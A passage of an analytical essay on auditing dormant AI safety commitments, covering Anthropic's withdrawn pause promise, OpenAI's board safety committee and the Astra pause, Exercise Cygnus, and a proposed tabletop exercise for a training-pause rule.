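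A readiness promise is easy to check if the company keeps ordinary records. The auditor would ask for the written pause procedure and, for each exercise, the date, the attendees and the faults they found. An exercise that found no faults would deserve closer scrutiny.

The annual third-party review of procedures could have checked some of this. Anthropic noted in version 2.2 that nobody had previously done such a review for this kind of policy. The reviewer could establish whether staff wrote the required reports, whether the board received them and whether tests took place on time, but the policy expressly excluded substantive outcomes from the review. A reviewer who thought that a model had obviously crossed a threshold would have had nowhere to record this if the right people had signed a report saying it had not.

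However, running exercises is a procedural commitment, so a reviewer under version 2.2 could have asked for proof that a pause exercise took place. Versions 3.0 and 3.4 keep the annual review but not the exercises. A reviewer could therefore find full compliance with the current policy without asking when the company last practiced stopping a run. None of these versions requires Anthropic to publish the reviewer's findings.

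Anthropic published its own review in October 2024, listing four shortfalls from the policy's first year. It had completed a round of tests three days late, and it had changed the tasks in one test without updating the policy. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one subject, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk.

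The missing techniques are the most serious of these, because weak testing can cause a company to miss a crossing. Anthropic responded by tracking such gaps systematically. It addressed the late tests and the missing buffer partly by changing the rules to allow a longer interval between tests and require no fixed buffer. Both changes had sensible reasons, since rushed tests are worse. Still, an auditor who read this in 2024 would have learned that the company might well revise a requirement it found hard to meet.

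### An audit in January 2026

If an auditor had examined the promise to pause in the last month before Anthropic began to replace it, they would have found plenty of evidence, though much better evidence for some links in the chain than for others.

| Link | Evidence the auditor could have requested | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|
| The condition arises | Past assessment reports, and new tests on saved copies of models | Whether the thresholds were set at the right level |
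| Someone detects it | Effective-compute readings, and the response to a false reading of 1x | Gains from fine-tuning |
| Word reaches the right person | The dates on which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer received each report | How fast an unscheduled warning would travel |
| That person has the authority to act | Separate interviews with both decision makers and each director | Whether they would bear the cost |
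| The action happens | The written pause procedure, records of exercises, and times for stopping runs after faults | Whether every copy of a run would stop |
| Work resumes on stated terms | The ASL-3 safeguards report and its yearly reapproval | The terms for ASL-4, which did not exist |

Anyone who read the policy carefully would have found most of its design faults, including the missing ASL-4 procedure and the footnote about competitors. They would also have seen how easily the company could withdraw the promise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, the board approved them after consulting the trust, and the new text had to be public before it took effect, but there was no waiting period. A company that expected a costly pause could have changed the rule first and complied with the policy throughout. The table has no row for this, but an auditor of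 any dormant promise should ask who can repeal it and how quickly.

The interviews might have revealed the most. The auditor could have asked each person what Anthropic should do if a model crossed an ASL-4 threshold while a competitor three months behind had no intention of stopping. Some would presumably have given the argument that the company published the following month. The auditor could then have reported that people responsible for the promise doubted it made sense in the circumstances most likely to call for it. The documents alone could not have supported that finding, except perhaps through a generous reading of one footnote.

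### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, two weeks after the statement about Claude Opus 4.6. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter safeguards for the most capable models are now largely recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following them unilaterally.

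Anthropic's main reason for weakening the commitment is a collective action problem. If one developer stops to improve its safeguards and the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models, which could leave the world less safe. In its announcement, Anthropic added that the ambiguity of its tests made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, that the US government had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and that some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 so that it was easy to meet, but decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy. That is to its credit, because a quiet weakening would have been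 much harder to spot.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes a conditional promise to delay, in an appendix on competitors. The promise applies to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and it covers two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it would delay its own as needed until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong safety argument, it would delay until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs.

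Neither situation covers a close race with one careless competitor, which is the case that worries most people. The first will also be rare if Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is right that leading American companies are usually no more than a few months apart. This trigger would be very hard to audit because it depends on what happens inside other companies. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but an auditor can't test that intention.

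The new policy is stronger in one respect. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make its own contribution to the risk small, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. Under version 2.2 they only had to receive the decision.

Critics have called the change a broken promise. Anthropic responds that it always described the policy as a living document and changed it openly, following the procedure it had set out. Anthropic did not break its own rules, but people who relied on the promise, including some who chose to work there, had good reason to think it would hold when stopping became expensive. Anthropic withdrew the promise before reaching the next levels, when they looked very hard to meet.

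### The incentive not to declare a crossing

When Anthropic declares that a model is highly capable, it takes on new duties. The promises in the appendix begin to apply, and the company must obtain an outside review of its risk report if it has made significant redactions. Failing to declare that a model has crossed the threshold has no such consequences. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on the risk assessment, so the people who would have to carry out the duties also judge whether they apply. Even people acting in good faith can easily respond to ambiguous evidence by asking for one more study before reaching a conclusion that would delay a product.

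The threshold has also changed. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of its researchers, which would be easier to reach. In July, it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Version 3.4 made a crossing more likely in one way, by also counting a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

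The July change soon mattered. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The finding seems very close to the threshold, but it would not count by itself if METR compared the actual pace with a hypothetical pace without AI, because the actual pace would also have to double. An auditor would start with the date of the July change and ask what speed-up the company itself estimated at the time.

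There are some checks on this incentive. At least 200 employees see the full risk report, and since April the trust has been able to request an outside review. Part of the policy may also no longer be dormant. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish article citing the Financial Times, reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy before its stock market listing.

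### A delay without a commitment

Anthropic slowed down nine months after it withdrew the promise. In September, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on risks could keep up. In an October roadmap, Anthropic promised a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027 (*Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, EconoTimes, 2026). On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep pace with development (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

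Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay's main aims were to secure model weights and to align the next model more closely with its developers' intentions. Amodei denied that any security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had disclosed several incidents involving its models earlier in the year. The company moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

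The delay is better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to pause than any interview. Anthropic accepted it in the same month that it sold shares to the public, and its chief executive called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The delay also supports the company's claim in version 3.4 that it remained free to pause without a rule. But Anthropic chose the timing, and postponing a training run is easier than stopping one that has already used weeks of computing time. The delay is therefore little evidence of what the company would do after a bad test result at an inconvenient time. An auditor also has no standard to apply to a discretionary delay, because Anthropic would have broken no commitment by starting on schedule in November.

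The delay did not settle whether a company should stop alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, replies that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Others have debated the same question under the name SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"). The writer Scott Alexander has argued against SURA, while Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have argued for it.

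Much of the disagreement is about how competitors would respond. If the nearest competitor is three months behind and continues at the same speed, a one-year pause delays the most advanced models by only three months, and the competitor leads for the other nine. This is Anthropic's case against stopping alone. The case is much weaker if a public halt by a leading company would shock governments or other developers into slowing down too, which is the idea behind the second half of SURA's name. Nobody has tried such a halt, so both sides are guessing. Häggström's principle depends less on how competitors would respond, since even a three-month delay would be worth having if the alternative were extinction.

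Anthropic also announced that for the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days as a starting point for the law. Häggström is scathing about the difference, and calculates that the 14-day wait would gain only 84 days over six generations of models.

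Unlike the promise to pause, though, the waiting period will be triggered every time Anthropic trains a new leading model, perhaps several times a year, which makes it easier to audit. An auditor can search the usage logs for the 14 days after training ended and see whether any researcher used the model for the forbidden work. People will disagree about which models advance the frontier and which research counts, but they will have actual cases to examine.

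## OpenAI's board safety committee and its power to stop a release

At Anthropic, two executives could decide that a model should go ahead, and the board only had to receive their decision. At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit parent's board can stop a release that the chief executive has approved. Outsiders don't know whether the committee has ever stopped one.

### From a test result to the board

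OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's safety framework, sets out the route for a safety concern. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, with two capability thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths. A model at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

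Before a release, staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study, such as a laboratory trial. For a model over a threshold, it also reads a report on the planned safeguards and recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand information, and the board can reverse the decision.

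The chief executive's side controls most of this route. Leadership appoints the advisory group's members and chair for one-year terms, and can decide without the group. The route has no deadlines like the 24 and 72 hours in the invented pause rule, only a "fast track" for emergencies.

The committee's access to information is a bigger concern. In the first version of the framework, OpenAI (2023) promised the board a monthly report on risks, a copy of each case that the advisory group sent to leadership, and documents "without needing to proactively ask". Version 2 drops all three promises and instead gives the committee "visibility into processes" and the power to require reports. OpenAI may still send the same papers, but if it doesn't, the committee has to know that something is wrong before it can ask about it.

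There is also some doubt about who now does the work at the start of the route. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, while OpenAI maintains that the team still exists. To help settle this, an auditor could check who wrote the capability reports before and after July.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It doesn't change how the company decides on releases, and it refers readers to version 2 of the Preparedness Framework for details of that process. The board's safety committee oversees material changes to the new document.

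### The safety drills

In the 2023 framework, OpenAI promised that its advisory group would call for safety drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year, so that staff could build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies. OpenAI wanted to work out how its response would hold up under the pressures of its own business and culture, which an auditor would also want to know about the pause rule. But the promise was weak, because leadership had the final decision on the drills too, unless the board overruled it.

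Version 2 mentions drills only in its list of changes, where OpenAI wrote that it would "deprioritize" them in favor of continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses. Red-teaming is a poor substitute for drills because it can show that a filter fails but doesn't test whether the chief executive would accept a delay in launch week or whether the committee could meet on a Sunday.

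Neither version mentions a drill that took place. When the Future of Life Institute asked about live drills, OpenAI cited the GPT-4o rollback instead. The recommendation to hold drills yearly stood for 16 months, from December 2023 to April 2025, so an auditor could reasonably ask for the records of at least one.

### What OpenAI agreed with California and Delaware

The committee's power has a firmer basis than the framework. In October 2025, OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social mission) controlled by its nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions.

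Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do this even if the framework's thresholds would allow the release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the same power. Both states also secured a rule that the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, when deciding on safety and security.

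The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The other three members sat on both boards when the deal closed. OpenAI must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, so withdrawing the committee's power to stop a release would be harder for OpenAI than withdrawing the promise to pause was for Anthropic.

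The agreements expressly cover halting a release, but not a training run. The committee also oversees model development and can require "mitigation measures", which might be enough to stop training. An auditor should ask each member and the chief executive whether they believe the committee has that power.

Because the committee can stop a release that falls below the thresholds, its power also has no fixed trigger. For the pause rule, the auditor could search for test scores above a set line. For the committee's power, a demand is any release that a careful committee should have stopped, and people will disagree about which releases those were. So even with complete records, the auditor can't show that no demand arose.

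A third uncertainty, which may matter more than the other two, is whether every release needs the committee's approval or goes ahead unless the committee objects. California's agreement calls for a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice", which could mean either. If the committee has to approve each release, the control is not dormant, and an auditor can test it like any other release gate. If silence counts as consent, an auditor may have nothing to inspect except the absence of objections. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) refers to "approval rights", but the contract should settle the question, and the attorney general is entitled to a copy.

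### Why an unused power looks like a used one

A few days after the agreements, O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, published an Associated Press interview with Kolter. Kolter said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever had to halt or mitigate a release, because its proceedings are confidential. ("Request" is weaker than the "require" in the agreements, though he may just have been speaking loosely.)

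If Kolter would decline to answer regardless of whether the committee had ever stopped a release, his refusal is not evidence either way. To keep the answer secret, he also has to decline every time, because if he said "never" one year and "no comment" the next, everyone would know that the committee had stopped a release in between.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. The committee may discuss flaws that attackers could use, and its members may speak more freely if nobody outside will read the minutes. But neither reason prevents OpenAI from disclosing how often the committee acts. The company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, which could include the number of releases the committee reviewed, delayed or approved with conditions. With only a few major releases a year, readers might guess which model was delayed, but this seems a minor drawback, since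 people usually notice when a major release is late.

The agreements don't oblige OpenAI to tell the attorneys general when the Safety and Security Committee uses its power to stop a release. California's officials can ask, because they meet members of another of the nonprofit's committees twice a year and senior company staff every quarter. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders can't yet judge the committee that way.

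### Astra, the first model at the Critical threshold

The strictest rule in version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" for a model at the Critical threshold until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This rule was dormant until the summer of 2026.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyberattack capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. It introduced stricter security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

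OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that the model had reached the threshold. The company had delayed parts of its development and release, and on August 28 it restarted a large training run that it had paused. An earlier two-week pause in some training had followed an incident involving OpenAI's agents. OpenAI now judged the safeguards sufficient and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

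Whether this was the halt that the framework called for depends on when OpenAI specified its Critical safeguards. If it had done so by August 7, the rule allowed work to continue. If not, a strict reader would expect all further development of Astra to stop, including work that met the new controls. OpenAI could reply that on August 7 it had only failed to rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold. But OpenAI wrote in its May document that it had treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. An auditor would ask for the document that specified the Critical standard, its date and the name of whoever approved it.

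Neither post mentions the committee. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch, reported that the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra and that Kolter had not commented publicly on the company's recent safety incidents. It is unclear whether the committee questioned the release at length or approved it quickly.

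Later that month, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar". Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns. The decision shows that OpenAI is willing to hold back a model, and it is some evidence that staff can settle problems before they reach the board. But researchers' concerns can lead to a delay either by persuading executives or by persuading the committee to overrule them.

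### What an internal auditor could inspect

The auditor would first need permission. OpenAI's agreement with California places the audit and risk committee in the company, while the safety committee belongs to the nonprofit. An auditor who reports to the company's board has no obvious right to read the minutes of its parent's committee, so the nonprofit's board should authorize the work. The auditor could then ask for:

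- **The charter.** The committee's authority comes from a written consent that the nonprofit's board signed on September 15, 2024, and from the contract with the company. The auditor would check who has to obey a halt and what happens if the company releases the model anyway.
- **Information rights.** When OpenAI gave the committee its present role in 2024, it said company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for "major" releases, as Peters reported in The Verge. The auditor would find out who decides what is major. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew is a good case to check.
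- **Papers for each release.** These should match what the advisory group saw, including failed tests and any dissent.
- **Time allowed.** The auditor would count the days between the arrival of the papers and the planned launch.
- **Minutes.** They should show which questions members asked, who answered and whether anyone followed up.
- **Conditions short of a halt.** The committee might have asked for a later date, fewer users or more monitoring. The auditor would check that the company met each condition before the launch.

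An auditor could start with the disputed release of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged the release had broken California's AI safety law. The group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The auditor can check whether the committee's papers mentioned that anything was unclear without deciding whether OpenAI broke the law.

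### If the minutes show no refusals

If the auditor reads all the minutes and finds that the committee has never refused a release, one explanation is that staff settle problems earlier. Few doctoral candidates fail their final examination, largely because supervisors hold back theses that aren't ready, and the staff who prepare the committee's papers could likewise hold back releases that aren't ready. OpenAI's process also favors compromise, because the advisory group tries to recommend actions that are as "targeted and non-disruptive" as possible.

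The other explanation is that the power is nominal. A critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because there is no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the company. This goes too far, because the committee's work is confidential, so we would expect a lack of public evidence either way, and the board did remove Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. But Altman soon returned, which may have made later directors wary of confronting him. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, said in the O'Brien article that the commitments could be a "really big deal" or just words on paper, and that nobody yet knew which.

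An auditor can learn little from the number of approvals about whether the committee's power is real. Suppose that staff fix most problems early, so that only one release in 50 reaches the committee in a state that it would refuse. After 20 releases, a committee with real power would still have a 0.98²⁰, or 67 percent, chance of never having refused one, compared with 100 percent for a powerless committee. An auditor who began with even odds should then put the chance that the power is nominal at 60 percent, which is weak evidence. These figures are invented, but with so few releases, other plausible figures would often give a similarly weak result.

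Other records would do much more to separate the two explanations.

| Record | If staff settle problems earlier | If the power is nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Launch plans | Dates move after someone raises a concern | Marketing fixes the date before the committee meets |
| Advisory group recommendations | Leadership follows them, or tells the committee when it does not | Leadership overrules some, and the committee never hears of it |
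| Messages among staff who prepare the papers | They fix a weakness because the committee will ask about it | They discuss how to word the weakness so that nobody asks |
| The committee's conditions | Members set specific conditions, and staff meet them before launch | Members set vague conditions or none |

The messages are probably the best evidence, because they would show whether the committee influences people when it isn't present. They are also the easiest to lose or take out of context, so the auditor should read them alongside the successive drafts of the papers.

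The first explanation also depends on staff being willing to raise problems. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned the committee and the advisory group that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They wrote a week after OpenAI fired them from its safety and alignment staff. Because they are in a dispute with the company, an auditor should not simply take their word. Confidential interviews and the number of concerns staff raised before and after the dismissals would help test the claim. If staff have stopped reporting problems, the committee's papers will show none, whether or not it has the power to stop a release.

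Even a favorable set of records might not include a case where the chief executive wanted to release a model and the committee disagreed. Without such a case, the auditor could conclude that the committee improves releases, but not that it would hold out against a determined chief executive. The auditor can at least test whether a refusal would take effect, by checking whether the company's release system requires a record of the committee's approval before making a model public. If it doesn't, the committee would have to rely on the executives it had just overruled to relay its decision.

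## Exercise Cygnus and what tabletop exercises can show

In October 2016, the British government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. Covid-19 arrived a little over three years later, and a public inquiry then obtained the exercise's papers, so outsiders can compare the rehearsal with a real emergency. They have no way to do this for the training pause that Anthropic once promised to rehearse or the safety drills that OpenAI promised.

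### Three days in October 2016

More than 950 people took part, according to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020). They came from the Department of Health and 12 other departments, the health service, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, which are partnerships of local public services.

In the scenario, a new influenza virus had emerged in June and the country was in the seventh week of its response. The pandemic would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 more deaths than usual. The government had ordered a vaccine, but it had not arrived.

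Participants worked from their usual offices, emailed and telephoned each other, and wrote reports for four meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. Ministers chaired two of them. Eight people playing journalists rang press offices and published stories based on the answers. The exercise was less realistic in that the government's scientific advisory group did not meet, and participants made decisions about mass burials and the rationing of hospital care with little idea of how the public would react.

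Public Health England concluded that the country's plans and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic", and recorded 22 detailed lessons. The national strategy, written in 2011, referred to organizations that no longer existed. Some bodies had no written plan and relied on staff who remembered the swine flu pandemic of 2009. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that social care could look after them.

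A careful reader could have found the defunct organizations without an exercise. The problem with social care was harder to see on paper, because the hospitals' plan could look sound until somebody asked the people it relied on. Exercises are good at exposing faults in how two plans fit together. Under the pause rule, for example, the evaluation lead and the risk officer might each have a sensible procedure that assumes the other will call first.

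Cygnus also made some capacity look better than it was. Only eight of 42 local resilience forums took part. One participant pointed out that Public Health England's managers were able to support every forum taking part in their area, but could not have supported all the forums there in a real pandemic.

### What became of the 22 lessons

By June 2020, five months into the pandemic, the government had fully addressed eight of the lessons and partly addressed six, and was still working on the other eight, according to an official progress table. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published the table as evidence. The count in January was probably no better.

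Two of the lessons from Exercise Cygnus called for "further work" on rationing hospital care and on coping with a surge of patients. Officials marked both as complete after the health service produced two internal briefing papers, although it was still developing the guidance that hospitals would use. A lesson that calls for further work is easy to close with a document, so an auditor checking the follow-up to an exercise should ask what people can now do that they could not do before.

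After Cygnus, officials drafted an emergency bill that proved useful as the starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020. But the most important recommendation, a single plan setting out who does what in a pandemic, was to come last in the program, and officials paused work on it to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

Hallett (2024), who chairs the Covid-19 inquiry, concluded in its first report, *Module 1 report*, that those preparations did not fully explain the delay and that the work would have been late even without them. Ministers had set up a board in March 2017 to act on Cygnus, with a deadline of early 2018. By August 2017, a senior official was warning that the program lacked resources. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and the ministerial committee above it had last met in February 2017. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary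 in 2018, told the inquiry that he had found the board's existence reassuring.

The results were not public, so hardly anyone outside government could apply pressure. In a submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, officials acknowledged that departments had until then declined every request to release the report. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the report only after another organization went to court in 2020.

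Hallett more broadly criticizes governments for concentrating on holding exercises and writing reports, which "became an end in themselves". She found that the UK would have been far better prepared if it had acted on what its exercises taught it. That is convincing for the exercises taken together, but acting on all 22 lessons from Cygnus would have done much more for overcrowded hospitals than for containing the virus. The UK government's *About Exercise Cygnus* acknowledges that the organizers did not design the exercise to consider other kinds of pandemic or ways of preventing widespread transmission. It started in week seven, after the period when containment might have worked.

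Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise held in February 2016, more closely resembled the Covid-19 pandemic. It simulated an outbreak of MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus, with 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. It produced 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The Department of Health never assigned the actions to anyone, and some, including the work on quarantine, remained unfinished.

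### How organizers build an exercise

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out the usual method in its *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (2006). It distinguishes tabletop exercises from functional exercises, in which people carry out their duties in a simulated setting. A risk officer who can say "I'd ring the board secretary" in a tabletop exercise has to make the call in a functional one, and may discover that the number is out of date.

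During Cygnus, officials wrote actual reports and ministers held actual meetings, so it was a functional exercise for them, but it was only a discussion for everyone further down the chain because nobody moved any patients. The organizers had prepared with a tabletop exercise, Cygnet, two months earlier. NIST recommends holding a tabletop exercise before a functional one, and also suggests that senior and operational staff hold separate tabletop exercises before a joint one.

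Organizers begin with objectives, which determine who needs to attend and what observers should look for. An objective should be specific enough for an observer to check, such as "find out whether a deputy can convene the board on a weekend" rather than "practice the pause rule." The scenario should be short, because participants who receive a long one tend to spend their time finding fault with it.

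Participants then receive new information at set times, in messages called injects. Planners fix each inject's time, sender, recipient, channel and exact wording. NIST's example is a message that a vehicle carrying backup tapes is stuck in traffic and will be three hours late. Planners also write down the response they expect to each event. This list helps an auditor because observers can't lower the standard afterward to fit what people did.

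Observers record what happens against criteria that the planners set in advance. At Cygnus, each organization supplied its own evaluator, so the evaluation was partly a self-assessment. Public Health England's list of the evaluations it received is blank for several departments, including the Treasury.

Everyone debriefs straight after the exercise. The UK Resilience Academy's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) recommends a second debrief within a few weeks, once the evaluators have analyzed their notes. A written report follows. NIST's advice is weakest on the last step, updating the plan, for which the person in charge of the plan "might assign action items". For a control that people may not need for years, each action should have an owner and a deadline, and someone other than the owner should check that the fault is fixed.

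### Whether exercises work

At the end of Cygnus, 93 percent of participants agreed that it had raised important issues and lessons, and none disagreed. But participants' opinions are a poor guide to whether anyone will act on what they learned. When minware's auditors reviewed that company's tabletop exercise, they inspected the record and accepted it. Cygnus would easily have passed the same check.

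Researchers often evaluate training with the four levels of the Kirkpatrick model, which cover whether participants liked the training, what they learned, whether they behave differently at work, and whether their organization gets better results. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, a review of literature from 2015 to May 2026, uses the model to check whether organizers' measures match the purpose of their exercises. The 93 percent figure belongs to the lowest level, participants' reactions, but an auditor of the pause rule needs evidence from the top two, behavior at work and organizational results.

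Most published studies provide little evidence on whether exercises improve the response to a real emergency. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* found 15 relevant articles, ten of which described and evaluated a single exercise. One of the more thorough evaluations, by So (2019), covered an online tabletop exercise on emergencies involving children. It surveyed participants before and after the exercise, then again one and six months later, and used observation forms from independent evaluators. This can show whether people remember what they learned, but not whether their hospital would cope better than one that held no exercise.

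The findings on participants are encouraging. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* summarizes a study by Syahirul Alim and colleagues, who tested participants' knowledge before and after training, scored their skills against a checklist during an exercise and interviewed them. The researchers found that participants were better prepared. Emaliyawati and colleagues found gains in teamwork, communication, knowledge and self-confidence.

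The gain in confidence can also mislead an auditor. If an exercise makes the risk officer more confident that the pause rule will work, but nobody corrects the contact list, the officer's answers in the next audit interview will be more reassuring but less accurate.

The techniques for assessing exercises are also in doubt. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* reports that, for lack of research, nobody knows whether they are effective. Better evidence would have to come from comparing, in real emergencies, organizations that had practiced with similar ones that had not. Such emergencies are rare, which is why people hold exercises. Until that evidence exists, an auditor has good reason to use exercises to look for faults but much less reason to treat a completed exercise as proof that a control works.

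### A three-hour exercise for the pause rule

An auditor would ask who took part in a drill, what emergency they faced and what went wrong. A ticked box in a survey, such as Z.ai's answer about live drills, doesn't include any of these details. The exercise below is meant to record them for the pause rule.

Suppose the company has corrected the faults that the design test found. The risk officer or a deputy can now order a temporary halt, and the board can meet at a few hours' notice. The exercise is meant to test whether staff report a doubtful result on time, whether a planned launch changes how they read it, whether a deputy can reach the board, and whether the board can say what safeguards would be adequate.

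Six participants sit in one room: the evaluation lead, the risk officer, the deputy, the chief executive, the head of product and the engineer on duty. The seven directors go about their normal day until someone calls them. An outsider leads the discussion and the internal auditor only observes, since an auditor who led it would be assessing their own work. The exercise opens with a 15-minute briefing, followed by a scenario set between Thursday and Sunday.

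| Time | Development | What the auditor records |
|---|---|---|
| 0:15 | **Thursday, 4 p.m.** A model scores 72 percent on a weapons test with a threshold of 70. A software fault marked ten of the 200 answers correct without checking them. A clean repeat will take 60 hours. | Whether anyone opens the rule, who first says that the result does or doesn't count, and when the evaluation lead would tell the risk officer |
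| 0:50 | **Friday, 9 a.m.** The head of product reports that a launch on Tuesday depends on three more days of training. A competitor will launch on Wednesday. | Who reopens the question of whether the result counts, and whether anyone orders a temporary halt |
| 1:25 | **Saturday, 10 a.m.** The risk officer boards a long flight and leaves the room. The deputy must tell the board. | Which directors answer, how long it takes to reach a quorum, and what the deputy leaves out |
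| 2:00 | **Sunday, 6 p.m.** The repeat test gives 71 percent. The safeguards team offers a filter that it has tested only on an older model, and the chief executive asks to resume or continue training. | Each director's vote and reasons, the evidence they ask for, and any written terms for resuming |

The first result is deliberately ambiguous. The model has 144 of 200 answers marked correct, but up to ten of those may be wrong, so its true score lies between 67 and 72 percent. The evaluation lead can't wait for the repeat test, because the 24-hour limit expires first. If nobody has told the risk officer by Saturday in the scenario, the auditor records a missed deadline and the facilitator tells the officer, so that the exercise can still test the rest of the chain.

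The order of the first two developments also matters. After each one, participants privately write down how likely they think it is that the model has crossed the threshold. The launch is not evidence about the model, so if the average estimate falls from 60 to 40 percent after they hear about it, that suggests commercial pressure is affecting how they read test results. A good technical argument made in the meantime could also explain the drop, so the auditor records each new point about the test itself.

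On Saturday, the discussion temporarily becomes a functional exercise. The deputy rings the directors from the company's actual contact list and begins each call by saying that this is an exercise. Meanwhile, the engineer logs in and stops a small test job, using the same account and command that would stop a real training run. The directors who answer join by video for the final decision.

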